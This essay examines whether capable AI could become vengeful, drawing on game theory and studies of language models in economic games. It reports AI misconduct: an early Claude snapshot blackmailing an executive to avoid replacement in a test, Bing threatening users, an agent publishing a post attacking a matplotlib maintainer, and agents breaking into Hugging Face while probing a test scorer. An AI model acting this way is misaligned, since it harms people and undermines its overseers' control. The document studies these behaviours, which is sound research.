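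o1 dates from 2024, and its scores say little about how well the best models of late 2026 decode ciphers. But familiarity still misled several newer models in June 2026, as their answers to the altered Monty Hall problem showed.

### Whether enough rules make a procedure

Nikankin and colleagues contrast a bag of heuristics with a robust algorithm. A robust algorithm can also use memorised rules or combine several rules, so neither feature distinguishes the two. People who add by the school method have memorised the sums of single digits, and the clock network combines five partial scores, none of which is reliable by itself.

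Two heuristics can be enough to add numbers exactly. If Claude's rough estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum, and Claude always gets the sum's last digit right, then the answer is the number closest to the estimate that ends in that digit.

The estimate has to be proportionally more accurate for larger sums. It can be off by almost 5 per cent for a sum near 100, but for a sum near 10 million it still has to be within 5, which is one part in two million. The school method avoids this problem because it repeats the same small step for each column, which makes it general enough to work on longer problems.

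Using many rules protects against errors only if the rules fail on different problems. Suppose a model takes a majority vote among 15 rules that are each right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 99.6 per cent of the time. But if 5 per cent of problems are unfamiliar in a way that makes every rule fail, the model will get those problems wrong, and adding more rules with the same weakness won't help.

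The evidence that rules fail together is stronger for some tasks than for others. The pneumonia detector failed at new hospitals because its most useful cue was no longer informative there. The orbit model failed when the task changed. The arithmetic study doesn't test this, because it only used numbers that fit in a single token. It does suggest that errors on those problems don't come from having too few rules. The problems Llama got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than the ones it got right, but those neurons supported the right answer slightly less.

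A capable model may not have to replace its heuristics to follow a general procedure. It can write the procedure out and use heuristics for each small step, as a person does with pencil and paper. Long calculations then need very reliable steps. If each step is right 99.9 per cent of the time and nothing catches the errors, a calculation with 20 steps will be right 98 per cent of the time, but one with 1,000 steps only 37 per cent. Running a computer program for the calculation would avoid this build-up of errors, and McCoy and colleagues propose something similar for tasks like their ciphers.

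This works best when there is a procedure to write out, as there is for arithmetic and ciphers but not for avoiding anchoring in a business estimate. A model might learn to ignore a number from a wheel of fortune, because many texts on anchoring mention that example, and still be influenced by an invoice number. To test whether it has learned to ignore irrelevant numbers in general, researchers would have to vary the number's source, much as Geirhos and colleagues moved the stars and moons.

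## Why a capable AI might or might not be vengeful

Retaliating in anger is another human heuristic. A capable AI might learn it from human writing or replace it with calculation, but in some situations retaliating in anger works better than calculating.

Suppose two AI agents trade on behalf of companies, and one cheats the other by delivering worthless goods. The agents will never meet again, nobody else will learn what happened, and the cheated agent can't get its money back. But it can pay $10 to make the cheat lose $50. An agent that punishes only for instrumental reasons would keep the $10, because the punishment can't change anyone's future behaviour. A vengeful agent would pay, because it wants the cheat to lose out. If the agents were going to trade again, either kind of agent might punish the cheat, so an observer could not tell them apart.

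### Revenge as an evolved deterrent

The usual explanation for human revenge is that it protected our ancestors from further harm. McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak, in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (2013), list threats they faced from one another, including violence, theft and damage to their reputation. Punishing an aggressor teaches the aggressor, and anyone watching, to expect less from exploiting the same person. Revenge can therefore be worthwhile even when the act itself loses money. A person who spends $300 to punish the theft of a $200 bicycle comes out ahead if this prevents two more such thefts.

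In his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, the economist Robert Frank offered an explanation for why people get angry instead of calculating. A thief who thinks the owner is coolly rational will expect the owner to give up a $200 bicycle rather than spend $300 pursuing it. If the owner is known for a bad temper, the thief will expect a pursuit and leave the bicycle alone. The temper makes the owner worse off after a theft, but it makes theft less likely if thieves can recognise the temper.

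In a review titled *Revenge*, Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019) found that people often don't care whether their revenge deters future harm, which suggests that deterrence isn't its only purpose. People do mention deterrence when asked to justify their revenge. But when they decide how severe a punishment should be, they pay more attention to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will prevent future harm. In economic games, they take revenge on partners they know they won't meet again. Vengeful people also tend to feel less safe from future harm than others do, which would be odd if they took revenge for protection.

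Revenge outside the laboratory is often a poor deterrent too. *Real-life revenge may not effectively deter norm violations* (2020) reports that revenge is about as severe as the offence but usually comes after a delay and in a different area of life, so the offender may not connect the two.

This evidence is about people's motives, which can differ from the reason a tendency evolved. People eat because they are hungry, but hunger evolved because food keeps them alive. Punishing a stranger in a one-off game is harder to reconcile with deterrence, but we would expect it from a shortcut that evolved among people who usually met again. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) concludes from the review that either vengefulness has spread to situations where it doesn't deter anyone, or it emerged partly for other reasons. The three wrote for the Center on Long-Term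 Risk, an institute that tries to prevent extreme suffering caused by advanced AI.

### How much retaliation cooperation needs

Game theory gives a standard for how much punishment deterrence requires. In the earlier ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 points per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. In a version with the same payoffs, a player who defects alone gets 5 while the other gets 0, and the players never know which round will be the last, so they can't reason backwards from it.

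Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. If the game has a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each round and the player is otherwise patient, δ is 0.9. The opponent uses a rule called grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. The player's total from cooperating throughout is

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

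Defecting now earns 5 points at once, but only 1 point in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

The numerator is what the player gains by defecting once, and the denominator is the difference in points between exploiting a cooperative opponent and being punished. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting is worth 14. At δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4, so even permanent punishment does not deter defection.

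A player loses little by threatening grim trigger as long as nobody defects. Once someone does, both players are stuck with 1 point per round and would prefer to go back to cooperating. If a player expects the opponent to see this and relent, the threat is less of a deterrent.

Tit-for-tat is much milder, but it copes badly with mistakes. Suppose both players use it and player A defects once by accident.

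| Round | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects in return |
| 3 | Defects in return | Cooperates |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects in return |

Each player only copies the other's last move, but the feud continues until another mistake. Each alternates between 5 points and 0, averaging 2.5 instead of 3. The next mistake may restore cooperation or make both defect at the same time. If mistakes keep happening occasionally, the long-run average is 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins.

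In 1992, the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed that a more generous version of tit-for-tat does better when players make mistakes. A generous player ignores some share g of the opponent's defections. The share can't be too large, or the opponent will exploit it. An opponent who defects once gains 2 points, getting 5 instead of 3. If this opponent cooperates in the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − g, which costs the opponent 3 points. Giving both rounds equal weight, defection doesn't pay if

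3(1 − g) ≥ 2

so g can be at most one third. With g at one third, an accidental defection leads to only two acts of retaliation on average before someone forgives.

An AI that punishes for instrumental reasons would therefore have reason to forgive fairly often, at least where it could mistake an accident for an attack. A vengeful AI lacks this reason because it values the retaliation itself.

### A planner that can calculate

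The simplest argument against vengeful AI is that a capable planner can work out when punishment pays. Suppose that punishing a thief costs 4 points, that each theft costs the victim 5, and that punishment cuts the chance of theft in each later encounter from 30 to 10 per cent. Each later encounter is then worth

(0.3 − 0.1) × 5 = 1 point

to someone who punishes. Punishment pays if there will be more than four such encounters, counting those with anyone who hears about it. A person's anger doesn't depend closely on this number, but an AI could estimate it. If no encounters will follow, as in the last deal between the two trading agents, the benefit is zero and the AI should do nothing.

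Like Omohundro's case for self-repair, this argument depends on how much effort the calculation takes. Estimating who will hear about a punishment may not be worth the effort, so a simple rule such as tit-for-tat may work better. The argument also assumes that the AI doesn't already value revenge. If it did, it would use its ability to calculate to take revenge more effectively.

### Whether selection will make AI ruthless

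AI systems also don't descend from ancestors who benefited from a reputation for revenge. But Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will shape them anyway. As Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?*, he starts from the three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some survive and reproduce more successfully than others, and they pass on their traits. AI systems meet these conditions, since developers build many different ones, keep those that do well and copy their features.

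Hendrycks expects competing companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to the most effective AI agents, which he expects to be deceptive and power-seeking. Animals evolved altruism mainly towards relatives and towards partners who could return a favour. He thinks these conditions are unlikely to hold for AI that is far more advanced than people. Software can also copy itself much faster than animals reproduce, so selection could change it quickly.

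Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and low aggression, and people often kill a dog that attacks someone or prevent it from breeding. Selection therefore leads to selfishness only if selfish individuals do better, and people decide which AI systems do better. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild. Developers also copy ideas from rival companies and redesign systems in large steps, which weakens the resemblance to evolution in nature.

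Commercial competition doesn't have to make a technology more dangerous, either. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where passengers, regulators and courts have given airlines reasons to prevent accidents. They accept that AI will be harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and engineers understand it less well than they understand aircraft. But they note that people bred animals for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

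A domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Breeders have deliberately made some dogs vicious, and an army could select AI for its ability to kill. An AI that understood how developers choose between systems might also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would have to be selfish already to have a motive for hiding it. That is a good reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness, but it is less reassuring about vengefulness, which a model could have learned from human text before anyone started selecting for good behaviour.

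Boudry and Friederich also expect selection to favour selfish and aggressive AI systems in one scenario, where the systems "go feral", copying themselves without human control and competing for computing power and money.

The dispute is about selfishness and dominance, so resolving it would tell us less about whether an AI would be vengeful. A purely selfish AI would retaliate when this benefits it and otherwise save its resources. Competition is more likely to favour vengefulness if the same AI agents meet repeatedly, recognise each other and remember who cheated, because a reputation for revenge is then useful. People might also select for vengefulness without meaning to. For example, a company choosing an AI agent to negotiate with suppliers would probably reject one that lets suppliers cheat the company.

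In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry goes further and doubts that today's systems have drives at all. He argues that a chatbot professing its undying love only appears to have romantic feelings, and that a chatbot that deceives likewise isn't pursuing any interest of its own. Presumably he would say the same about a chatbot that threatens revenge. But he accepts that an AI that merely imitates deceptive people can be worrying. If an AI agent deletes someone's files in imitation of an angry employee, it makes little difference to that person whether the agent was really angry.

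### When a fixed disposition works better than calculation

Calculating case by case has a disadvantage that greater intelligence doesn't remove. Suppose a supplier deals with a buyer only once and can cheat. The buyer can then retaliate, but would lose more by doing so.

| | Supplier | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier is honest | 0 | 0 |
| Supplier cheats, buyer lets it go | +4 | −4 |
| Supplier cheats, buyer retaliates | −4 | −6 |

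A buyer who has been cheated loses 4 by letting it go and 6 by retaliating, so a buyer who calculates at that point will let it go. A supplier who foresees this will cheat. If the buyer always retaliates and the supplier knows it, the supplier stays honest and the buyer loses nothing. The buyer therefore benefits from being disposed to retaliate, even though retaliating would never be worth it at the time.

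The disposition can deter a supplier who isn't certain the buyer will retaliate. If the supplier thinks the buyer will retaliate with probability q, cheating is worth 4(1 − q) − 4q, which is negative when q is above one half. The disposition can also benefit the buyer when some suppliers cheat anyway because they haven't heard about it. If their share is m, the buyer loses 6m on average, compared with 4 for a buyer who always gives in, so the disposition helps as long as m is below two thirds.

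Making the buyer better at calculating doesn't solve this problem, and could make it worse if suppliers become more confident that the buyer will do the sensible thing. This is why greater capability need not eliminate the disposition to retaliate, and why Omohundro thought an agent could gain by adopting a desire for revenge and showing it to others. The problem is smaller if the buyer expects to make many more deals that other suppliers will see, because protecting its reputation is then an ordinary instrumental reason to retaliate.

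A capable AI might commit itself to retaliating without any desire for revenge. A person can't easily prove that they will keep a promise to retaliate, and a bad temper partly makes up for this by making the threat more believable. An AI could let the other party inspect its program. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists a 2026 post by DiGiovanni suggesting that advanced AI systems may be able to make credible commitments that people can't. The page also lists work on games between programs that can base their decisions on each other's code.

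Such an AI complicates the test with the last deal. It might pay the $10 to punish the cheat even though nobody will ever know, because it is following an earlier commitment to punish every cheat. A vengeful agent would also pay, but because it wants to punish the cheat. Researchers could try to tell the two apart by looking at how severe a punishment each would choose in advance. In the supplier example, taking away anything above 4 points makes cheating unprofitable, and the retaliation in the table takes away 8. An AI interested only in deterrence would choose the milder punishment if it worked equally well, while a vengeful AI might prefer the harsher one.

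### Four ways an AI could become spiteful

Vengefulness is one form of spite, the desire to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. Macé and colleagues worry about spite because it makes destructive conflict more attractive. Suppose that two AI systems can either divide 10 units of a resource equally or fight, and that fighting would leave the first with 4 units and the second with 1. If the first AI cares only about its own share, it will settle, because 5 is more than 4. If it also counts each unit the other gets as a loss of s units, settling is worth 5 − 5s and fighting is worth 4 − s, so it will fight if s is greater than one quarter.

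Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could produce such a motive. One is that spite is useful as a commitment device. In the supplier example, suppose a buyer gets 3 points' worth of satisfaction from hurting a cheat. That buyer values retaliation at −6 + 3 = −3 and letting it go at −4, so the buyer prefers to retaliate and the threat is believable. If training rewards only the material result, it will favour this buyer, whom nobody cheats, over the calm one who loses 4 points.

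This works only if others can detect the motive. Macé and colleagues cite game-theoretic models in which selection doesn't favour such preferences when they are hidden. They expect more selection for spite in games like Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The more certain a driver is that the other will go straight, the less they can gain by doing the same, so a reputation for recklessness is valuable.

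Spite can also be a direct proxy for reward, even if it doesn't influence anyone's behaviour. Suppose an AI has a score of 6 and its rival has 9, and the AI can either raise its own score by 2 or lower the rival's by 4. If it raises its own score, it still trails 8 to 9, but if it lowers the rival's, it leads 6 to 5. Developers who keep whichever AI scores higher will therefore select for sabotage.

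A reader commenting on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* pointed out that language models had not been trained this way, by competing with other agents. Since then, *SPIRAL* (2025) has trained language models to reason by having them play zero-sum games against themselves, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) compares several such methods on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In one of its games, each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word.

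These experiments aimed to improve models' skills and did not study spite, and a model can learn to win word games without becoming spiteful elsewhere. The closest evidence of a change in attitude comes from *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), which found that ordinary reinforcement learning with several agents made language models opportunistic, although they were initially inclined to cooperate. The trained models could exploit even advanced commercial models. Opportunism is closer to calculation than to revenge, though, because an opportunist harms others only for its own benefit.

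A third possibility is that a model learns spite from people. If people who demonstrate negotiation often retaliate for no benefit, a model trained to imitate them may do so more accurately by becoming spiteful itself. Even demonstrators who aren't spiteful could appear to be. Macé and colleagues note that human negotiators often overestimate how far one side's gain is the other's loss, and someone who believes this will treat the other side's success as a setback. This possibility applies most directly to today's language models, because pretraining exposes them to a lot of writing about grudges and revenge. The pretraining data also includes plenty of forgiveness, so what a model picks up depends on the context and on post-training, as it does with cognitive biases.

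Finally, spite could result from a failure to generalise, in which an AI extends something it learned in training to situations where it does harm. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* illustrates this with two AI agents that have learned to cooperate because each plays grim trigger, a strategy of punishing any defection forever. Neither defects, so neither carries out the punishment. Both get 3 points per round, and they would get the same if the punishment lasted for two rounds or were ten times as harsh, so training gives the agents no incentive to correct an excessive punishment.

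After training, one agent misreads a harmless action as a defection. It punishes the other agent from then on, and both get 1 point per round instead of 3. If the developers had made the agents misread each other now and then during training, endless punishment would have lowered their scores, and training could have favoured more forgiving agents.

A network's tendency to learn simple solutions could make this worse. Macé and colleagues suggest that "harm those who defect" may be easier to learn than working out which punishment is useful in each case. Human vengefulness might have spread in a similar way, and they mention religious beliefs that condemn sinners to eternal torment, a punishment out of proportion to any offence. The emergent misalignment experiments show that narrow training can lead to broad hostility in language models, but not that it creates a specific wish for revenge.

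### Making an AI less spiteful

Macé and colleagues propose changing what training rewards and what the AI trains on. Developers could judge agents by their own scores instead of their rank, and partly reward them for benefiting others. They could also search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful behaviour in them, which would expose punishments that ordinary training never triggers. They could replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, tell human demonstrators how to handle conflicts, and filter spiteful examples out of the training data.

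Developers need a way to distinguish spite from punishment that serves a purpose. An AI that never retaliates would deter no one, so penalising all retaliation would remove something useful. Macé and colleagues therefore call for better tests, including ways to examine an AI's reasoning about why it punishes. Examining this reasoning would be difficult with language models, since what they write doesn't always reflect how they reached a decision.

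Macé and colleagues also worry that other AI systems could exploit a less spiteful one. If rivals know that an AI won't take revenge, they may offer it worse deals, like the supplier who cheats the calm buyer. They expect this effect to be fairly small, because rivals may not know how spiteful an AI is or may have committed to a strategy before finding out. This argument is plausible, but it also limits the case for spite as a deterrent, because spite that rivals can't detect doesn't deter them, and removing it wouldn't weaken the AI in negotiations. The risk is greatest if AI systems become good at reading each other's motives. In that case, a visible commitment to limited punishment could replace the spite.

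The proposals are partly a safeguard in case developers fail to give an AI the goals they intended. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because an agent has a reason to preserve what it wants, so a motive it acquires early may last. They are much less sure that developers can influence the final goals of an AI whose training has already gone wrong. Reducing spite early should help if the AI's early motives shape those goals predictably, but it may achieve nothing if the goals end up unrelated to those motives. On balance, they consider reducing spite moderately more likely to do good than harm.

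The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* mentions unpublished research on whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games, in which players compete for a fixed total, makes models spiteful in general. The research would test the proxy for reward directly, but the institute's list of research for 2025 and 2026 includes no paper with the results.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's more recent work approaches spite through the characters that a language model can adopt. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* describes a shift from measuring dangerous traits to understanding and steering how they emerge, with more emphasis on spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. The Center has helped develop inoculation prompting, a technique in which developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leave it out when people use the model. In a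 simple test, every training response was in Spanish and in capital letters. With the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added during training, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English.

If this also works for spite, developers could train a model on records of real negotiations so that it learns to bargain without learning to hold grudges. But according to a 2026 follow-up on the institute's list, prompts similar to the training instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait, so a user who told the model to get even might make it vengeful again.

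## How language models behave when wronged

Most of the evidence on how language models respond to being wronged comes from economic games, in which researchers decide how much a player loses by retaliating and whether the players will meet again. The results seem to conflict, in large part because the games reward different behavior. In one game, GPT-4 did not forgive a player who had betrayed it once, while in a different game the later GPT-4o hardly ever punished anyone.

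### Forgiveness in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. A player using the grim trigger strategy would do the same, so the behavior looks like a grudge.

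A selfish player without a grudge would also have kept defecting. Under the payoffs in the previous section, defecting against someone who always cooperates earns 5 points per round, while cooperating earns 3. The game also had a fixed length, so a player who reasons backwards from the last round will defect throughout.

But when the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player could make mistakes, it went back to cooperating in the third round, even though it would still have earned more by defecting. It may have treated the other player's defection as an accident, or taken the remark as a hint that it should forgive.

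*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) found a similar reluctance to forgive in a five-round game. A "fair" version of GPT almost always cooperated in the first round, but after a round in which it cooperated and the opponent defected, it cooperated again only about 2 per cent of the time. But models aren't generally hostile in this game. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do.

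*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers. The table shows how often some of them cooperated across several cooperation games, depending on whether their opponent had cooperated or defected in the previous round.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
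| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 "strict reciprocators". The figures don't support this distinction well, since GPT-4.1 forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro. They also can't be used to tell a grudge from strict reciprocation, because tit-for-tat and grim trigger both answer a defection with a defection. The two rules differ only after the opponent starts cooperating again, when tit-for-tat also cooperates but grim trigger keeps defecting.

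With the payoffs in Affonso's main game, a player can forgive up to a third of defections without making defection profitable. All the models in the table forgave less often than that. But some of their opponents always defected, and forgiving them would have achieved nothing.

The models differed more clearly in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth. Gemini's behaviour suggests calculation, because it stopped cooperating exactly when its opponent could no longer punish it. This doesn't show whether Gemini would give anything up to hurt an opponent who had cheated it, because defecting in the prisoner's dilemma always earns more in the current round, so a vengeful player and a greedy one make the same choice.

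### Apologies and compensation

Models forgive far more often when they can talk to each other. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, read the other's message and then chose whether to cooperate in the next round. In a second experiment, an apologising copy could also take over some of the other's penalty points. The table shows how often the exploited copy cooperated after the other apologised.

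| Model | Apology, no compensation possible | Apology with compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 43% (14 cases) |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 100% (29 cases) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 100% (8 cases) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 21% | 3% (30 cases) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated after only 0.4 per cent of defections in Affonso's games, so how often a model forgives depends heavily on the situation. The apology may explain only part of the difference, since the wronged copy of Claude still cooperated 46 per cent of the time when the offending copy did not apologise, perhaps because the experiment had already raised the subject of making amends.

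The offending copies chose whether to apologise and pay compensation, so the table can't establish that compensation caused forgiveness. For Claude and Mistral, compensation coincided with less cooperation. Some of the defections may not have been retaliation. In one exchange, Claude proposed that both players cooperate by choosing Option A, which actually meant defecting. A wronged copy that believed this would have defected while trying to cooperate.

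### When punishment costs something

A better test is whether a model will give up points to punish someone when it can expect nothing in return. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) had four models and 1,017 people each observe one player split 30 points with another, keeping 15 to 20. The observer had 10 points and could reduce the first player's earnings to zero by giving up a set number of them, which ranged from 0 to 9 across trials. The game was anonymous and players met only once, so the observer could not gain a reputation or protect itself from the first player.

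The models punished much more often than people did. The odds that o3-mini would punish were 11.7 times the human odds. If people punished 20 per cent of the time, for example, o3-mini would punish about 75 per cent of the time.

People punished more when the division was more unfair and less when punishing took more of their own points. The models' punishment jumped between 15–15 and 16–14, then stayed about as high for more unfair divisions. The models also responded less than people did to how many points they had to give up. "Punish any unequal split" is a heuristic that leaves out most of the relevant information. An observer that follows it strictly may give up 9 of its own 10 points to take 16 from someone who kept one point more than an equal share.

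Liu and colleagues also asked the participants to rate how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. In people, the correlation between this rating and punishment of unfair divisions was −0.19, so those who felt worse punished slightly more. The correlation was −0.62 in DeepSeek-R1 and −0.73 in o3-mini. Asking for the ratings itself increased punishment, and in three of the four models the increase was larger than in people.

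These ratings don't show that the models punished because they felt something like anger. Once a model has described an unfair division as very unpleasant, that description is in its context when it decides whether to punish, and predicting human text well includes predicting that upset people punish. Each model also began with a persona prompt, so it may have been portraying a person. The unfair division had harmed someone else, which makes punishing it closer to enforcing a rule than to taking revenge.

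Models were much milder when they could also reward each other. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and could contribute to a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven players shared one pool, a player got back only about 0.23 tokens (1.6/7) for each token they contributed, so each did best by contributing nothing. But if everyone contributed everything, each player earned 12 tokens more than if nobody contributed.

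Players could choose a group that allowed rewards and punishments. A member could spend one token to give another member one token or take away three. The table compares the models with people in the earlier experiment the game is based on. Free riders are players who contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| | Punishments per reward | Free riders |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.66 | near 0% by the end |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0% |
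| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.05 | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 0.60 | 69% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 0.22 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 0.88 | 30% |

People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. The comparison is too favorable to the four models without reasoning training, because they had no free riders to punish. But o1-preview had plenty and still relied on rewards. DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini were also tested in the study by Liu and colleagues, where models could only punish or accept, and the models punished readily. How severe a model looks can therefore depend on the game.

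Players in the public goods game couldn't hold personal grudges, because the researchers changed the players' labels every round. A player could see that someone had contributed nothing but couldn't recognise that player in the next round.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looked for retaliation more directly. He tested six Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in a four-player public goods game and measured the correlation between the punishment a player received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. The correlations ranged from −0.13 to +0.12, so punishment received explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in punishment given.

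This result may reflect the experiment's design more than the models' behavior. Teo's published prompt for the punishment decision lists what each player contributed in the current round but doesn't mention earlier punishments. If the models received only this prompt, they had no information about those punishments, so even a model strongly inclined to retaliate would show correlations near zero. The software also recorded unreadable answers as zero punishment, which would tend to weaken any real correlation.

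Some of the punishment made little sense as either revenge or deterrence. The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters tended to punish the players who contributed most, and two of them did so in the first round, before anyone had a reason to retaliate. The largest model tended to punish players who contributed little. Allowing punishment slightly reduced final contributions at every model size, whereas among people it raised them by about 12 tokens.

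### Whether capability predicts retaliation

None of these studies found that retaliation steadily rises or falls with capability. Teo's comparison isolates size best because all six models belong to one family, but his retaliation scores showed no trend and may not measure retaliation.

In Affonso's study, a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Cooperation by OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash. Both companies' models became more capable, so capability alone can't explain the opposite trends. Differences in post-training are a plausible cause, though the study didn't test them.

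Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70 per cent of the time and its small Haiku models about 40 per cent. But the larger models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with one trial per combination, while the small ones also played against other models. Most of these models respond to what their opponents do, so the difference in opponents could explain some of the gap.

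Reasoning seems to make models more attentive to their own costs. In Liu and colleagues' study, the two reasoning models gave more weight to the price of punishment than the other two did. In the public goods game, o1-mini often explained that it would earn more by contributing nothing. This kind of calculation gives a model less reason to take revenge or to cooperate.

Yet o3-mini punished more relative to its rewards when it reasoned for longer. Punishments made up about 18 per cent of its sanctions at the low reasoning setting and 47 per cent at the high one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the high setting only once, and that run also had more free riders. A calculating player might punish more in order to deter them.

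### What happens when researchers amplify "anger"

Games record only what a model does. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of representations of emotion inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters who experienced particular emotions, then recorded its internal activity as it processed them. To find the pattern for anger, they averaged the activity for the angry stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions:

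anger vector = average activity for anger − average activity for all emotions

A vector here is a list of numbers that gives the direction in which anger shifts the model's activity. The researchers could add a multiple of it to that activity while the model worked on something else. If this changes the model's behaviour, the anger pattern can influence decisions and isn't just a by-product of reading about angry people.

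One test was a fictional scenario in which the model works as a company's email assistant. It learns from the emails that the company will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of attempts without any added emotion.

Blackmail in this scenario is instrumental, because the model threatens to reveal the affair to avoid being replaced. Adding a moderate amount of the anger vector made blackmail more common. But with a large amount, the model tended to expose the affair to the whole company. This harmed the executive but also removed the model's leverage, since the affair was no longer secret.

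Of the behaviours in these experiments, this one looks the most like human revenge, because a calculating blackmailer would have kept the secret as long as the threat might work. The result suggests that a strong enough representation of anger in the model can override a plan that would serve its goal better. This fits the view that models learn both the concept of anger and the habits of angry people from text.

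The study doesn't show that Claude is vengeful or that it feels anything. The researchers had artificially amplified the anger, and an intervention that strong may have disrupted the model's planning. The model could have exposed the affair because it lost track of its plan, not because it preferred to see the executive suffer. The researchers also tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the released version rarely blackmails anyone.

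### An agent's attack on a programmer

Language models have threatened people outside experiments too. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot threatened several users, including a student who had published its confidential instructions. It told him it would not harm him unless he harmed it first. Bing could search the web and write replies but had few ways to carry out a threat.

Newer agents can act on their own. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, described one such case in a series of blog posts in February 2026. An AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun had submitted a small change meant to make the library faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human contributor who understands the change. The agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post that named him and accused him of prejudice against AI and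 of rejecting the code out of insecurity. After people objected, it published an apology.

The agent's operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The operator denied telling the agent to attack him or reading the post before it went online. Nobody has been able to verify this account fully, but Shambaugh also thought the agent had most likely acted without being told to.

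The operator also shared the agent's personality file, which included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to let people or other AI systems bully it. An agent with these instructions could easily treat a routine rejection as bullying. Agents of this kind can edit their own personality files, so this one may have written some of the instructions itself.

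However, the instructions didn't tell the agent to research Shambaugh or question his motives. It could have learned to do so from online quarrels, in which rejected contributors often accuse maintainers of abusing their power. The later apology also follows a familiar pattern, as people who write such posts often back down when readers turn against them.

The agent may also have been trying to get its code accepted, since public criticism could have pressured Shambaugh to reconsider. The attack would then be a form of coercion and wouldn't require a grudge. But insulting a maintainer is a poor way to get code accepted, and asking for another review would have been easier.

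The personality file and imitation together seem to explain the attack best. The file encouraged the agent to fight back, and human writing gave it examples of how. But one incident isn't enough to confirm this explanation, and because the operator had switched between models from several companies, the incident isn't evidence about any particular model. Researchers could test the explanation by giving many copies of an agent the same rejection, with and without the instruction not to back down.

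The attack on Shambaugh was just as public whatever caused it. AI agents can also do serious harm without a grudge. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents were mainly trying to understand how their test's scorer worked.

### How to test for vengefulness

To detect vengefulness, researchers need a situation in which the model must give something up to harm the offender and can't gain anything by doing so. One example is the last deal between the two trading agents in the previous section, where the cheated agent can pay $10 to make the cheat lose $50.

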